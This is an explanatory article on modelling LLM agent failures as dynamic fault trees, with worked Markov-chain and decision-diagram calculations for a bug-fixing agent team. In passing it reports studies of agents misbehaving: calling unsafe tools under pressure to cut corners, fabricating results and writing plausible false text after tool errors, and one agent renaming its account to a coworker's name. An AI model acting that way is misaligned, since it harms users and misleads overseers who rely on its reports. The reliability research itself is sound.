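# Whether AI agent failure models can be solved exactly as dynamic fault trees

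## Dynamic fault trees, exact solution and AI agents

A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for a study of the Minuteman missile's launch control, and engineers now use it routinely in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. A dynamic fault tree adds gates whose output can depend on the order of failures, on spares and on triggers. Engineers can use the tree to calculate how likely the system is to fail if they assign each component a probability of failure or a failure rate.

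The same approach could apply to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a database and reading the results. It too fails through combinations and sequences of smaller faults. If those faults are modeled as a dynamic fault tree, a computer might be able to calculate the agent's probability of failure exactly, or only estimate it by simulating many random runs and counting the failures. Whether an exact calculation is possible depends on the shape of the tree and on how well real agents fit that shape.

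### The gates

The top event of a fault tree is the system failure whose probability the analyst wants. Basic events are failures that have their own probability or rate and are not broken down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An AND gate fails when all its inputs fail, just as a twin-engined aircraft loses all thrust only if both engines stop. An OR gate fails when any input fails, as a torch goes dark if either the bulb or the battery dies. A voting gate fails when at least k of its inputs fail, so a controller that follows the majority of three thermometers fails when two of them fail.

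If two independent inputs each fail with probability 0.1, an AND gate fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and an OR gate with probability 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. A two-out-of-three voting gate whose independent inputs each fail with probability p fails with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 0.028 for p = 0.1.

A tree that contains only these gates is static, meaning it accounts for which components have failed but not when. Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1992), in *Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems*, gave an example where that is not enough to determine whether the system has failed. A system has one active unit, one standby unit and a controller that switches between them. If the controller breaks after the switchover, the standby is already running and the system keeps working. If the controller breaks first, nothing can bring the standby into service and the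 system fails with the active unit, even though the same two components have failed in both cases.

Dynamic fault trees have a priority-AND gate, which fails only if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. For example, it can represent a failure that occurs only if the controller fails before the active unit.

A spare gate models the replacement of failed components with spares. For example, if four car wheels share one spare, the car can continue after the first puncture but not after the second. A cold spare cannot fail until it is in use, a hot spare fails at the same rate in storage as in service, and a warm spare can fail in storage but at a lower rate than in service. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) lists cold spares among the features that a static tree cannot model faithfully.

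In a functional dependency gate, one triggering failure makes several other components fail. When a network switch fails, for example, every computer behind it drops off the network, but a computer's failure doesn't affect the switch. The gate can also disable a cold spare before it is turned on, and Dugan and colleagues point out that this is the only way such a spare can fail in storage.

The sequence enforcer restricts the order in which failures can happen. For example, a tyre's tread wears through before the cords beneath it start to fray. The enforcer is easy to confuse with the priority-AND gate. *One Net Fits All* (2018) explains that a priority gate allows every order and only checks whether the right one occurred, while the enforcer rules the other orders out. An analyst who draws a sequence enforcer is assuming that the other orders cannot happen, and if that is false, the tree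 omits real failures.

### A spare solved by hand

For example, a component might fail at a constant rate L of 0.01 per hour and have an unpowered spare that fails at the same rate once it is running. Because the rate is constant, a component that has run for a hundred hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The component's chance of surviving t hours is exp(−Lt).

That lack of memory lets a Markov chain represent the system. A Markov chain is a model that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Three states are enough here:

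```
[0: original runs, spare off] --L--> [1: original dead, spare runs] --L--> [2: both dead]
```

There is no arrow directly from state 0 to state 2, because the cold spare cannot fail before it starts, and there are no backward arrows, because nothing is repaired.

Write P0, P1 and P2 for the probabilities of being in each state at time t. State 0 only loses probability, at rate L, so

dP0/dt = −L·P0, which gives P0 = exp(−Lt).

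State 1 gains what state 0 loses and itself drains at rate L:

dP1/dt = L·P0 − L·P1.

Multiplying both sides by exp(Lt) turns this into d/dt[exp(Lt)·P1] = L, and so P1 = Lt·exp(−Lt). The remaining probability belongs to state 2:

P2 = 1 − exp(−Lt)(1 + Lt).

For one hour, exp(−0.01) is 0.990050, which times 1.01 is 0.999950, so P2 is about 0.00005, or one failure in 20,000 such hours. A static AND gate over the same two components treats the spare as running from the start and gives (1 − exp(−Lt))², about 0.0001, which is twice the correct value. Over a hundred hours the relative gap is smaller but still large, with 0.26 for the cold spare and 0.40 for the AND gate.

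In larger systems, the benefit of a cold spare depends on what else can fail. Dugan and colleagues modelled a parallel computer with sixteen processors in four groups, each with one spare, over a ten-hour mission. Keeping the spares unpowered cut the computed probability of failure by about a third. They called the gain modest because much of the risk came from a second fault occurring while the machine was recovering from the first.

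### Exact solution and simulation

Software can extend the three-state calculation above to large trees. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes Storm, a program that takes a dynamic fault tree, generates a Markov chain from it and computes the probability of reaching a failed state. Storm handles both continuous-time chains, like the one above, and discrete-time chains. "Exact" in this field usually means computed numerically to a set precision, without random sampling. PTC's *Dynamic Gate Calculations* describes a commercial package in which the user chooses that precision. Numerical iteration can still stop too early, so Storm offers safeguards against this and, as an option, arithmetic in exact fractions.

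Simulation can instead estimate the probability of failure. For the spare, a program would draw a random lifetime for the original and another for the spare, check whether they add up to less than an hour, repeat this many times and report the fraction of runs that failed. The fraction approaches 0.00005, but slowly, because only about one run in 20,000 fails.

Rare failures are thus the plainest reason to want an exact answer. Exact answers also help show which inputs matter. Doubling L to 0.02 raises the one-hour failure probability of the spare system from 0.00005 to 0.0002, a fourfold rise that the formula gives at once and a small simulation could easily miss. Solvers can produce such figures for every basic event. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes the Birnbaum index, which is the system's failure probability given that a component has failed, minus its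 failure probability given that the component has not. An exact calculation also gives the same number every time, so if two analysts get different results, they know the difference comes from their models and not from sampling noise.

### What an agent is, and why its failures have an order

An agent's base model is the trained language model it runs on, and many agents can run on the same base model at once. The agent works in a loop, and each pass through the loop is a step, in which the model writes out some reasoning or a plan, calls a tool, and gets the result back as text. The agent's context is the text it carries from step to step, including its earlier outputs and any stored memory.

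An agent that handles refunds might look up the order, fetch the refund policy, calculate the amount and issue the payment. If the policy tool returns last year's version without an error message, the old rule stays in the context as a latent error. The next step calculates correctly from it, and the customer receives the wrong sum two steps after the mistake. A checking tool could compare the amount with the current policy before payment. If the checker fails before catching the error, the wrong payment goes out, but if it fails afterwards, no harm follows. As with the switch controller, the order of events matters, and a static tree cannot distinguish the two cases.

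Researchers who study failed runs describe the same pattern. *FALAT* presents a method for tracing such failures, which is difficult because an early mistake corrupts the state of the run while many later steps look locally reasonable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes chains of agents in which each agent typically treats flawed input as a valid premise for its own work. Measurements support this, at least for faults planted in controlled tasks. On the ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37.15% lower when a tool silently returned corrupted content than when it returned an explicit error.

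Research on blame for agent failures now includes timing in the definition of failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines a decisive error as a pair, the responsible agent and the time step. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses the earliest action whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. These definitions are useful for a fault tree but incomplete. In the refund example, correcting either the policy lookup or the checker would make the run succeed. *AgenTracer*'s definition selects only the earlier of the two, but a fault tree would need both.

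Two conventions of reliability engineering need adjusting for AI agents. An agent's time is most naturally measured in steps, so a failure probability per step replaces the rate per hour. The classic models also leave out repair. Dugan and colleagues assume that nobody repairs the system while it is in use, and Basgöze and colleagues exclude repairs too. But an agent carries out a repair when it rereads its context and corrects an earlier mistake.

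### Four helpful properties

Because the order of failures matters, a Markov chain may need a separate state for each sequence in which components can fail. Junges, Guck and colleagues warn that state-based analysis of dynamic fault trees suffers severely from the resulting growth in the number of states. Four properties of a tree limit this growth.

- Independent modules: a part of the tree that shares no event with the rest can go to the solver alone, and its answer then stands in the larger tree as a single basic event.
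- Interchangeable parts: if several components are identical, the solver can merge states that differ only in which of them has failed, and keep a count. This is symmetry reduction.
- Few shared dependencies: when only a few triggers or shared causes (conditions that raise several components' failure probabilities at once) reach across the tree, the analyst can solve the tree once for each of their states and average the results by probability, which is called conditioning.
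- Short memory: if the next failure depends on only a little of the past, each state has only a little to record.

Solvers already exploit some of this automatically. Volk, Junges and Katoen (2016) built one that detects identical subtrees and independent parts, and drops components whose failure can no longer affect the result. Schilling's *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) states that exponential growth forces the analyst to define small dynamic modules that are independent of the rest of the model.

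The last property is doubtful for agents. A language model computes its next output from its whole context, so a chain that carries only the latest state forward is a modelling assumption, as *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges of its own chain.

### Exact about the model

An exact solution applies only to the tree as drawn, and even then the result can depend on how the solver interprets the gates. Katoen (2023) gives an example in conference slides. Two solvers calculated the probability that a small tree, with components that fail at rates 0.1 and 0.5, would fail within one time unit. DFTCalc returned 0.0175, which is the probability that the 0.1 component fails and the 0.5 component fails after it, both within that time. Storm returned 0.3935, which is 1 − exp(−0.5), the probability that the 0.5 component fails within that time, whether or not the other does. Neither program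 made a numerical error; they apply different rules for how failures pass through combined gates.

With agents there is the further question of whether the tree matches the thing. The nearest published failure-logic model comes from Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. Three agents on different base models read the same page of a chemicals register and return its hazard codes, and a voter keeps the codes that a majority report. In fault-tree terms the system fails if the voter fails or if at least two agents fail:

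P(system) = v + (1 − v)·F,

where v is the voter's failure probability and F the probability that two or more agents fail. However good the agents, the result cannot fall below v. The tests covered nine substances with ten runs per agent on each. Composing the agents' separate records, and assuming that they fail independently, gave a system failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. Fitting the same kind of estimate directly to the voted answers gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but the model was on the pessimistic side, and the ranges themselves leave out sampling error. The model is also static: no failure in it has a position in time.

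*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) accounts for time by fitting a Markov chain to records of agent runs. States such as planning, calling a tool or retrying eventually lead to success or failure, and a closed formula gives the probability of success within any number of steps. The formula agreed with simulation, to within the study's 5% threshold, on 500 random chains at each of five sizes, the largest with 500 states. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the chain describes agents accurately. The evidence for that comes from controlled, synthetic runs, and using raw records from the SWE-bench and τ-bench benchmarks remains future work. The chain also has no gates, so it cannot show which combination of component failures caused a run to fail.

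Searches of preprint servers and the wider web found no published dynamic fault tree of a language-model agent, though related work exists. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates a Markov chain of agent behaviour from past runs to predict safety violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies it as the only study in its collection that treats safety probabilistically. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Storm to obtain exact guarantees for language models that choose actions, but only when each choice depends solely on the current state. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses AND and OR gates in a network of steps that lead to harm.

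## Drawing the fault tree of a multi-step agent

Suppose a company uses a team of agents to fix software bugs. Three workers running on the same base model attempt the same fix separately, for 50 steps each, and a reviewer accepts the majority answer. A fallback model service takes over if the main one goes down. The company wants to know how often the team accepts a wrong fix.

To draw the fault tree, an analyst chooses the top event, decides what unit to use for counting opportunities to fail, lists the basic events, connects them with gates and marks anything that several parts share. The order matters because a probability per step means little until the analyst has defined "failure" and "step".

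### Choosing the top event

An observer has to be able to tell whether the top event happened in each run, which is harder for agents than for pumps. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable answers, and that a test can pass on one run and fail on the next even if the system hasn't changed. Bug fixes are among the easier cases because the company can run tests that the workers never saw, but those tests have to cover behaviour. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a chess program, written by a team of agents, that passed superficial checks such as whether the code compiled but had bugs when it ran, because no check compared it with the rules of chess.

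Where no such test exists, the analyst can score a run from its log or ask another language model to judge it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did both. It put 12 agents through 1,072 simulated work scenarios, each under two sets of instructions, while another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners. The log score was the share of runs in which the agent called a tool that the scenario listed as unsafe. The judge score was the share of runs that a language model called unsafe after reading the whole record, and it averaged 47.1%. Scoring from the log gives the same result every time but covers only the listed tools. The judge can catch unsafe behaviour that nobody listed, but it can also be wrong.

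The definition also has to cover runs that end without an answer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs from public collections. Of these, 72 ended in a wrong output and 23 in no answer. Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that came with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, includes 58 from a hand-built team. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of these 58, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent with an error. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

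For the bug-fixing team, the top event is that the team accepts a fix that fails the hidden tests. The program that runs the team behaves like the one in Who&When. If the workers lose access to their model partway through, it submits whatever patches exist, so a model outage leads to a wrong fix. If the program stopped and reported the outage instead, the analyst would need a second tree with the top event "no fix delivered".

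### Fixing the unit of exposure

A step is a good unit for counting reasoning mistakes, because the agent can make a new one each time it writes. A tool call is a good unit for wrong arguments, an hour for outages, and a whole task for conditions that exist before the run starts, such as an ambiguous bug report.

The choice can completely change how a run looks. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker where to find some code. It renamed its own account to the coworker's name, sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the damage.

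Failures can also make a run longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. One mistake in such a run looks like a rate of 1 in 80 per step, although the task needed only 20. A fixed budget, such as the 50 steps in the example, limits this distortion. Fifty steps is also realistic, since Huo and colleagues report that agents often take more than 40 to resolve a software issue.

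The analyst then converts everything to the chosen unit. A service that goes down once in 1,000 hours on average has a probability of about 0.000008 of going down during a 30-second step. Conditions that exist before the run starts don't convert this way. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts tasks into those the same model always completes, those it always fails, and those where the outcome varies from run to run. Suppose that 10% of 50-step runs fail. If the failures come from a constant chance at each step, that chance is 1 − 0.9^(1/50), about 0.0021, and 19% of 100-step runs would fail. If instead 10% of the tasks always fail, doubling the number of steps leaves the failure rate at 10%. The analyst needs to run each task more than once to distinguish the two cases, and also needs to check whether the chance per step is constant.

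Figures taken from other studies need the same care. The 47.1% that Jia and colleagues measured is a rate per episode of at most four turns, under pressure from a simulated user. Spread evenly over four turns, it would be about 15% per turn. At that rate nearly every 50-step run would become unsafe, a conclusion their experiment doesn't support.

### Listing the basic events

The natural starting point is MAST, the failure taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built for teams of agents. Six experts read records of about 150 runs, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 modes. A language model then labelled 1,642 runs with those modes. The last column below gives a possible way to represent each mode in a fault tree.

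| MAST failure mode | Share | Place in a fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys task specification | 11.8% | basic event, per step |
| Disobeys role specification | 1.5% | basic event, per step |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | loop that uses up the step budget |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | trigger for later mistakes |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | loop that uses up the step budget |
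| Conversation reset | 2.2% | trigger for later mistakes |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | basic event, per task |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | result of earlier events |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | basic event, per message |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | missed correction, under an AND gate |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | basic event, per step |
| Premature termination | 6.2% | basic event, per task |
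| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | missing check, under an AND gate |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | missed mistake, under an AND gate |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels, not of the runs. The 9.1% for incorrect verification is therefore not a verifier's error rate, either per run or per check. The labels also contain errors. Compared with human experts, the language model found 77% of the modes that were present, and 83% of those it reported were correct.

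Some MAST modes are not basic events. Wang and colleagues assigned MAST modes to their own runs and traced each failure back to where it began. In 44 runs, a verifier approved something that was already wrong. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. A fault tree should represent incorrect verification as an AND gate over an earlier mistake and a check that misses it. Otherwise the analyst cannot calculate how much a better check would help. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, so a tree that treats those modes as independent events may count one failure twice.

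MAST concentrates on how agents work together. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers more of the surrounding system. It codes 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers report bugs. Each record has a failure type, a source (the agent, its surroundings or both), a stage of the work and the capability involved. The source label is the most useful one for a fault tree, because a tool that is down affects every agent that uses it, while an invented argument in a tool call is the calling agent's own mistake. The symptom can be the same failed call in both cases. The largest group in the GitHub data is 771 failures that arose while agents were carrying out actions, of which 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself. Li and colleagues warn that their frequencies reflect what people report, not how often failures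 happen.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, group ten failure modes under reasoning, control flow and action. They also built a test set by injecting failures into successful runs, because a capable agent may repair an early mistake and finish the task anyway. They chose the mix of failures in that set, so its proportions don't indicate how common each mode is.

The list has to match the system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context. The three workers work separately, so the first two come off the list for them. Step repetition should stay, because a single agent can also loop, and Bi and colleagues include step loops among their ten modes.

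A short log will also miss rare events. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs recovered 80.8% of the labels, missing about five, while samples of 2,000 recovered 99.2%. In general, an event that never occurs in 50 independent runs could still have a probability of almost 6% per run, at 95% confidence. It is sensible to add a basic event for causes that nobody has seen yet.

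### Labels, rates and orders

These studies supply names and counts, but seldom rates. To calculate a rate, the analyst has to know how many times the event could have occurred, including in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports figures for both failed and successful runs. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, while incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. If half of all runs fail, a run with step repetition fails with probability 0.71/(0.71 + 0.59), about 0.55, and a run with incorrect verification fails with probability of about 0.83. An analyst who looked only at the failed runs would have ranked repetition as the bigger problem.

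Information about order is even scarcer, but the study by Wang and colleagues provides some. In its 88 runs from Who&When, the mistake entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 68 of all 95 runs, something contradicted the mistake before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven of those.

A language model made these annotations, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well human annotators would agree with them. The model's starting points fell within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 52 of the 88 runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. If the order is in doubt, the analyst can replace a priority-AND gate with a plain AND gate, which counts both orders and so gives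 an upper bound.

### Connecting the events with gates

Much of the tree is static. Steps that must all succeed feed an OR gate, because one uncorrected mistake is enough to spoil the result. The analyst should record every cause of a failure, not just the first, since Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. A majority vote is a voting gate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this kind of redundancy and consensus to make a system reliable without improving the individual agents.

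A fallback model is a cold spare for reasoning mistakes, because an idle model cannot make them, and a hot spare for outages, because its provider's servers can go down whether or not the team is using them. One main service with one hot spare behaves exactly like an AND gate, so that pair alone does not need a dynamic tree. Order starts to matter when the tree includes the switch that moves the workers to the fallback. This switch plays the same part as the controller in the example from Dugan and colleagues. When the fallback starts, it takes over the old context, including any latent errors.

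A priority-AND gate models a check that fails before a mistake arrives, with the check's failure as the left input and the mistake as the right. This gate fits checks that break and stay broken, such as a test server that has crashed without anyone noticing. A plain AND gate is enough for a reviewer that works but overlooks one mistake in ten. Its inputs are the mistake and a miss with probability 0.1.

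A tool outage is a functional dependency, because one trigger disables the same step for every agent that calls the tool. Agents don't always stop when that happens. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on 22 incidents from eight weeks of a live agent system and describes how an error leaks into the context and the agent then writes plausible but false text from it. An outage can therefore lead to a wrong answer or no answer, and the analyst needs a probability for each.

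### Marking what is shared

A condition that affects several branches should appear in the tree once, with an arrow to each branch, not as separate copies. The difference is large under a voting gate. In the earlier two-out-of-three example, three workers that each fail independently with probability 0.1 give a failure probability of 0.028. If their failures instead all fall on the same 10% of tasks, where their shared base model always fails, all three fail together and the probability is 0.10.

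For the bug-fixing team, the obvious candidates are the base model, the bug report, the tools and the model provider. Wang and colleagues found ten runs in which a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the answering agents never received the real question. Hardware faults can also damage the base model. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies faults that corrupt a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Every later call then uses the same corrupted model.

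If a shared condition makes its dependents fail outright, the analyst draws a functional dependency. If it only makes failure more likely, the analyst treats it as a shared cause and gives each dependent two failure probabilities, one with the condition present and one without. For agents on the same base model, the difference between the two has to be measured.

### Where the standard gates fit badly

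Retries and self-correction are forms of repair, which the classic gates leave out. The evidence on how often agents succeed at repair is one-sided, because the sample of Wang and colleagues contains only failed runs and so misses most successful repairs. Of its 95 runs, 34 contained some response to a problem, usually a retry or a new plan, and no response fully removed the wrong state. The sample does include some successful repairs. In 11 runs the human label marked an earlier step than the one Wang and colleagues chose, and in most of those the agents later repaired the earlier error. Repair rates measured on one model are also hard to apply to another. On the benchmark in *When Tools Fail*, fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model scale than general task execution did.

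The easiest remedy is to define the basic event as a mistake that the agent never corrects. This keeps the tree free of repair, but it ignores any harm that a mistake does before the agent corrects it. To model repair explicitly, the analyst adds arrows back from failed states in the Markov chain. Over a fixed 50 steps, the solver can still carry the probabilities forward one step at a time, so the arrows themselves add little computation. Losing a shortcut adds more, because the solver that Volk and colleagues built can safely drop components that no longer matter only if a failed gate stays failed.

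Loops cause a different problem, because each basic event in a classic tree happens at most once, but an agent may edit, test and edit again any number of times. With a fixed step budget, the analyst can treat every step alike and record only whether a mistake has occurred. A limit on retries requires more states. If each worker may retry three times, the solver has to keep a counter with four values for each worker. Three workers then have 4³ = 64 combinations of counter values, and the solver may need a copy of every other state for each combination.

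The agent also chooses its actions, including whether to run a check, while the connections in a fault tree are fixed. The analyst can estimate a probability for each choice from logs. This keeps the model a plain Markov chain, but the estimates hold only while the agent keeps choosing the same way. Alternatively, the analyst can leave the choices open, which turns the model into a Markov decision process. The solver then searches for the best and worst sequences of choices and returns a range of failure probabilities.

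Finally, standard trees use exponential lifetimes in continuous time, while agents fail at discrete steps. A failure probability of 0.01 per step converts to a rate of −ln(0.99), about 0.01005 per step, and the chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.605 either way. But two failures can fall in the same step, which never happens with independent exponential lifetimes. Suppose a check breaks with probability 0.01 per step and a mistake arrives with the same probability. Within 50 steps, the check breaks strictly before the mistake arrives with probability 0.076, or 0.080 if ties count. Simultaneous failures matter more to the solver because they add transitions. With ten working components, a state in continuous time has at most ten transitions, one for each failure. In discrete time, any combination of the ten can fail in a single step, which gives up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes.

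### The tree for the bug-fixing team

The team's tree has seven basic events and one shared cause:

```
wrong fix accepted  [OR]
├─ R: reviewer passes a wrong fix against the majority
└─ wrong majority  [VOTING, 2 of 3]
   ├─ W1: worker 1 makes a mistake and never corrects it
   ├─ W2: same for worker 2
   └─ W3: same for worker 3

model service lost  [OR]  --functional dependency--> W1, W2, W3
├─ both services down  [HOT SPARE: M main, B fallback]
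└─ switch breaks first  [PRIORITY-AND: S switch, then M]

D: base model misjudges this kind of bug  --shared cause--> W1, W2, W3
```

The team accepts a wrong fix if at least two workers submit one, or if the reviewer passes a wrong fix that the majority did not give. A worker submits a wrong fix if it makes a mistake and never corrects it, or if the model service becomes unavailable before the worker finishes. The service becomes unavailable if both the main service and the fallback go down, or if the main service goes down after the switch has broken. An outage counts only if it outlasts the program's retries, so the tree does not model repair.

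The workers run in parallel, so one unit of time is one step by each of them. W1 to W3, M, B and S have a probability per step. R and D have a probability per task, R because the reviewer acts once, after step 50, and D because the type of bug is settled before the run begins. If the reviewer runs on the same base model as the workers, D needs a fourth arrow, to R.

The tree simplifies the agent in some ways. It counts any two wrong fixes as a wrong majority, which overstates the risk when the fixes differ. It gives workers the same error rate on the fallback as on the main service, although the fallback may run a different model with other weaknesses. It also counts the service as lost if the switch and the main service fail in the same step.

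The company would need seven numbers to use this tree: the workers' probability of a mistake per step with and without D, the probabilities per step of M, B and S, and the probabilities per task of R and D. Repeated runs on past bugs would help it estimate the workers' figures and D, and the providers' outage records would help with M and B. S is harder to estimate, because a broken switch goes unnoticed until the main service fails. To measure it, the company would have to shut off the main service from time to time and see whether the workers move to the fallback.

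## How exact solvers shrink a dynamic fault tree and how far they get

Ten components can fail in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the order of failures matters, there are 9,864,101 possible histories: one with no failures, 10 with one, 90 with two, 720 with three, and so on up to 3,628,800 with all ten. With twelve components there are about 1.3 billion. A Markov chain with one state per history soon becomes too large for any computer's memory, so a solver has to leave out as much of that detail as it can without changing the answer.

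A solver's state can usually leave out most of the order in which events failed. A priority-AND gate with ten inputs needs only 12 states, one for each number of failures in the right order (0 to 10) and one for any failure out of order. A tree would need the full order only if it compared nearly every pair of events, and comparing every pair of ten events takes 45 priority gates. *Advancing Dynamic Fault Tree Analysis* (Volk, Junges and Katoen, 2016) describes a solver whose states therefore record the current status of each gate and event: operational, failed, fail-safe (no longer able to fail) or "don't care". They also record which component each spare gate is using.

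### Rewriting the tree

The analyst can often shrink the tree before running a solver. In the bug-fixing team's tree, a functional dependency makes all three workers fail when the model service is lost. Three failed workers always produce a wrong majority, so an outage causes the top event. The analyst can delete the functional dependency and connect "service lost" directly to the top OR gate without changing the top event's probability.

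Junges and colleagues automated rewriting of this kind, and *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a summary of their research, reports a speed-up of one or more orders of magnitude. Rewriting by hand is easy to get wrong. In *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis using an Integration of Theorem Proving* (2017), Elderhalli, Hasan and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that each simplified tree was equivalent to the original. They then solved the original and simplified forms of five benchmark trees in Storm. In the best cases, simplification cut the number of states by a factor of six and the solving time by a factor of 133,000.

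### Finding the modules

The next step is to find modules, which are parts of the tree that share no event with the rest. Basgöze and colleagues use a method that Dutuit and Rauzy published in 1996. The program walks the tree from the top, always taking the leftmost unexplored branch, and numbers each visit to a node. It visits a gate on the way down and again on the way back up. A gate is the top of a module if every visit to the events and gates beneath it falls between the gate's own first and last visits.

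The rewritten tree for the team has these visit numbers:

```
wrong fix accepted  [OR]                    1, 18
├─ R                                        2
├─ service lost  [OR]                       3, 12
│  ├─ both services down  [HOT SPARE]       4, 7
│  │  ├─ M                                  5 (and again at 10)
│  │  └─ B                                  6
│  └─ switch breaks first  [PRIORITY-AND]   8, 11
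│     ├─ S                                  9
│     └─ M                                  10
└─ wrong majority  [VOTING, 2 of 3]         13, 17
   ├─ W1                                    14
   ├─ W2                                    15
   └─ W3                                    16
```

The gate "both services down" is not a module. The program visits it at steps 4 and 7 but visits M again at step 10, because M also feeds the priority-AND gate. "Service lost" is a module, since all visits to M, B and S fall between steps 3 and 12. "Wrong majority" is also a module. The program follows each connection only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Functional dependencies and sequence enforcers require small changes to the method, because they link events without being their parents.

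### Solving each module with the method that suits it

In 1997 Gulati and Dugan proposed solving the dynamic modules as Markov chains and the static remainder with a method that needs less computation. Basgöze and colleagues built a modern version into Storm-dft, the part of Storm that handles fault trees.

In the team's tree, the only dynamic module is "service lost". It needs four states:

```
[all working] --M--> [running on fallback] --B--> [service lost]
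[all working] --B or S--> [main works, no usable fallback] --M--> [service lost]
```

Suppose M and S each fail at a rate of 0.001 per step and B at 0.002. The chain then gives a 0.0057 probability of losing the service over 50 steps, which becomes the probability of a new basic event, L.

What remains is static, and a binary decision diagram can solve it. This is a flowchart that asks about one basic event at a time and ends in "system failed" or "system works". Branches that lead to the same remaining question share a node. The solver starts at the last question and works backwards. At each node, it multiplies the event's probability by the result of the "failed" branch, multiplies the remaining probability by the result of the other branch, and adds the two. With a failure probability of 0.1 for each worker and 0.01 for the reviewer, the diagram gives:

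| Question | If failed | If not | Probability of system failure from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3 | system failed | system works | 0.1 |
| W2, if W1 failed | system failed | ask W3 | 0.19 |
| W2, if W1 did not fail | ask W3 | system works | 0.01 |
| W1 | ask W2 | ask W2 | 0.028 |
| L | system failed | ask W1 | 0.0336 |
| R | system failed | ask L | 0.0432 |

Six nodes replace the 32 combinations of five events. The team accepts a wrong fix in 4.3% of tasks. With a plain AND gate instead of the priority-AND gate, the rate would be 4.4%, so the order of failures hardly matters with these numbers.

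The shared cause D isn't in the table because the solver conditions on it, evaluating the diagram once for each state of D. The service module doesn't involve D, so the solver needs to solve it only once.

The diagram uses only each event's probability of having failed by the end, so it works with any lifetime distribution. This suits R, which has a probability per task and no rate. But Storm-dft requires exponential lifetimes for the Markov chains in the dynamic modules. A module that feeds a priority-AND gate also can't be reduced to one probability, because the gate depends on when the module failed.

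Decision diagrams can grow large too, depending on the order of the questions. Basgöze and colleagues give an example in which the same small tree needs seven nodes in one order and six in another. For larger trees, a competing program, SCRAM, sometimes produced diagrams more than ten times smaller than Storm-dft's, mainly because it uses a different order. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Fault Tree Reliability Analysis via Squarefree Polynomials*, notes that the diagram is exponentially large in the worst case and that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly for every tree.

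### Shrinking the chain inside a module

Modules don't help with a dynamic part that has no independent pieces, but the other reductions work inside it. In the team's tree as first drawn, for example, the functional dependency ties the workers and the service into one module of six basic events, which have 1,957 possible histories.

| Reduction | States left |
|---|---|
| One state per history | 1,957 |
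| Record only the present statuses and stop at system failure | 25 |
| Discard failures that no longer matter | 21 |
| Merge symmetric workers | 11 |
| Merge states with the same future | 7 |

The 25 states are 4 × 6 working states and one failed state. The 4 comes from the workers, since either none is wrong or one of the three is. The 6 comes from the main service, the fallback and the switch. While the main service works, the fallback and the switch can each be up or down, which gives four states. Once the workers have moved to the fallback, the switch can be intact or broken, which gives two more.

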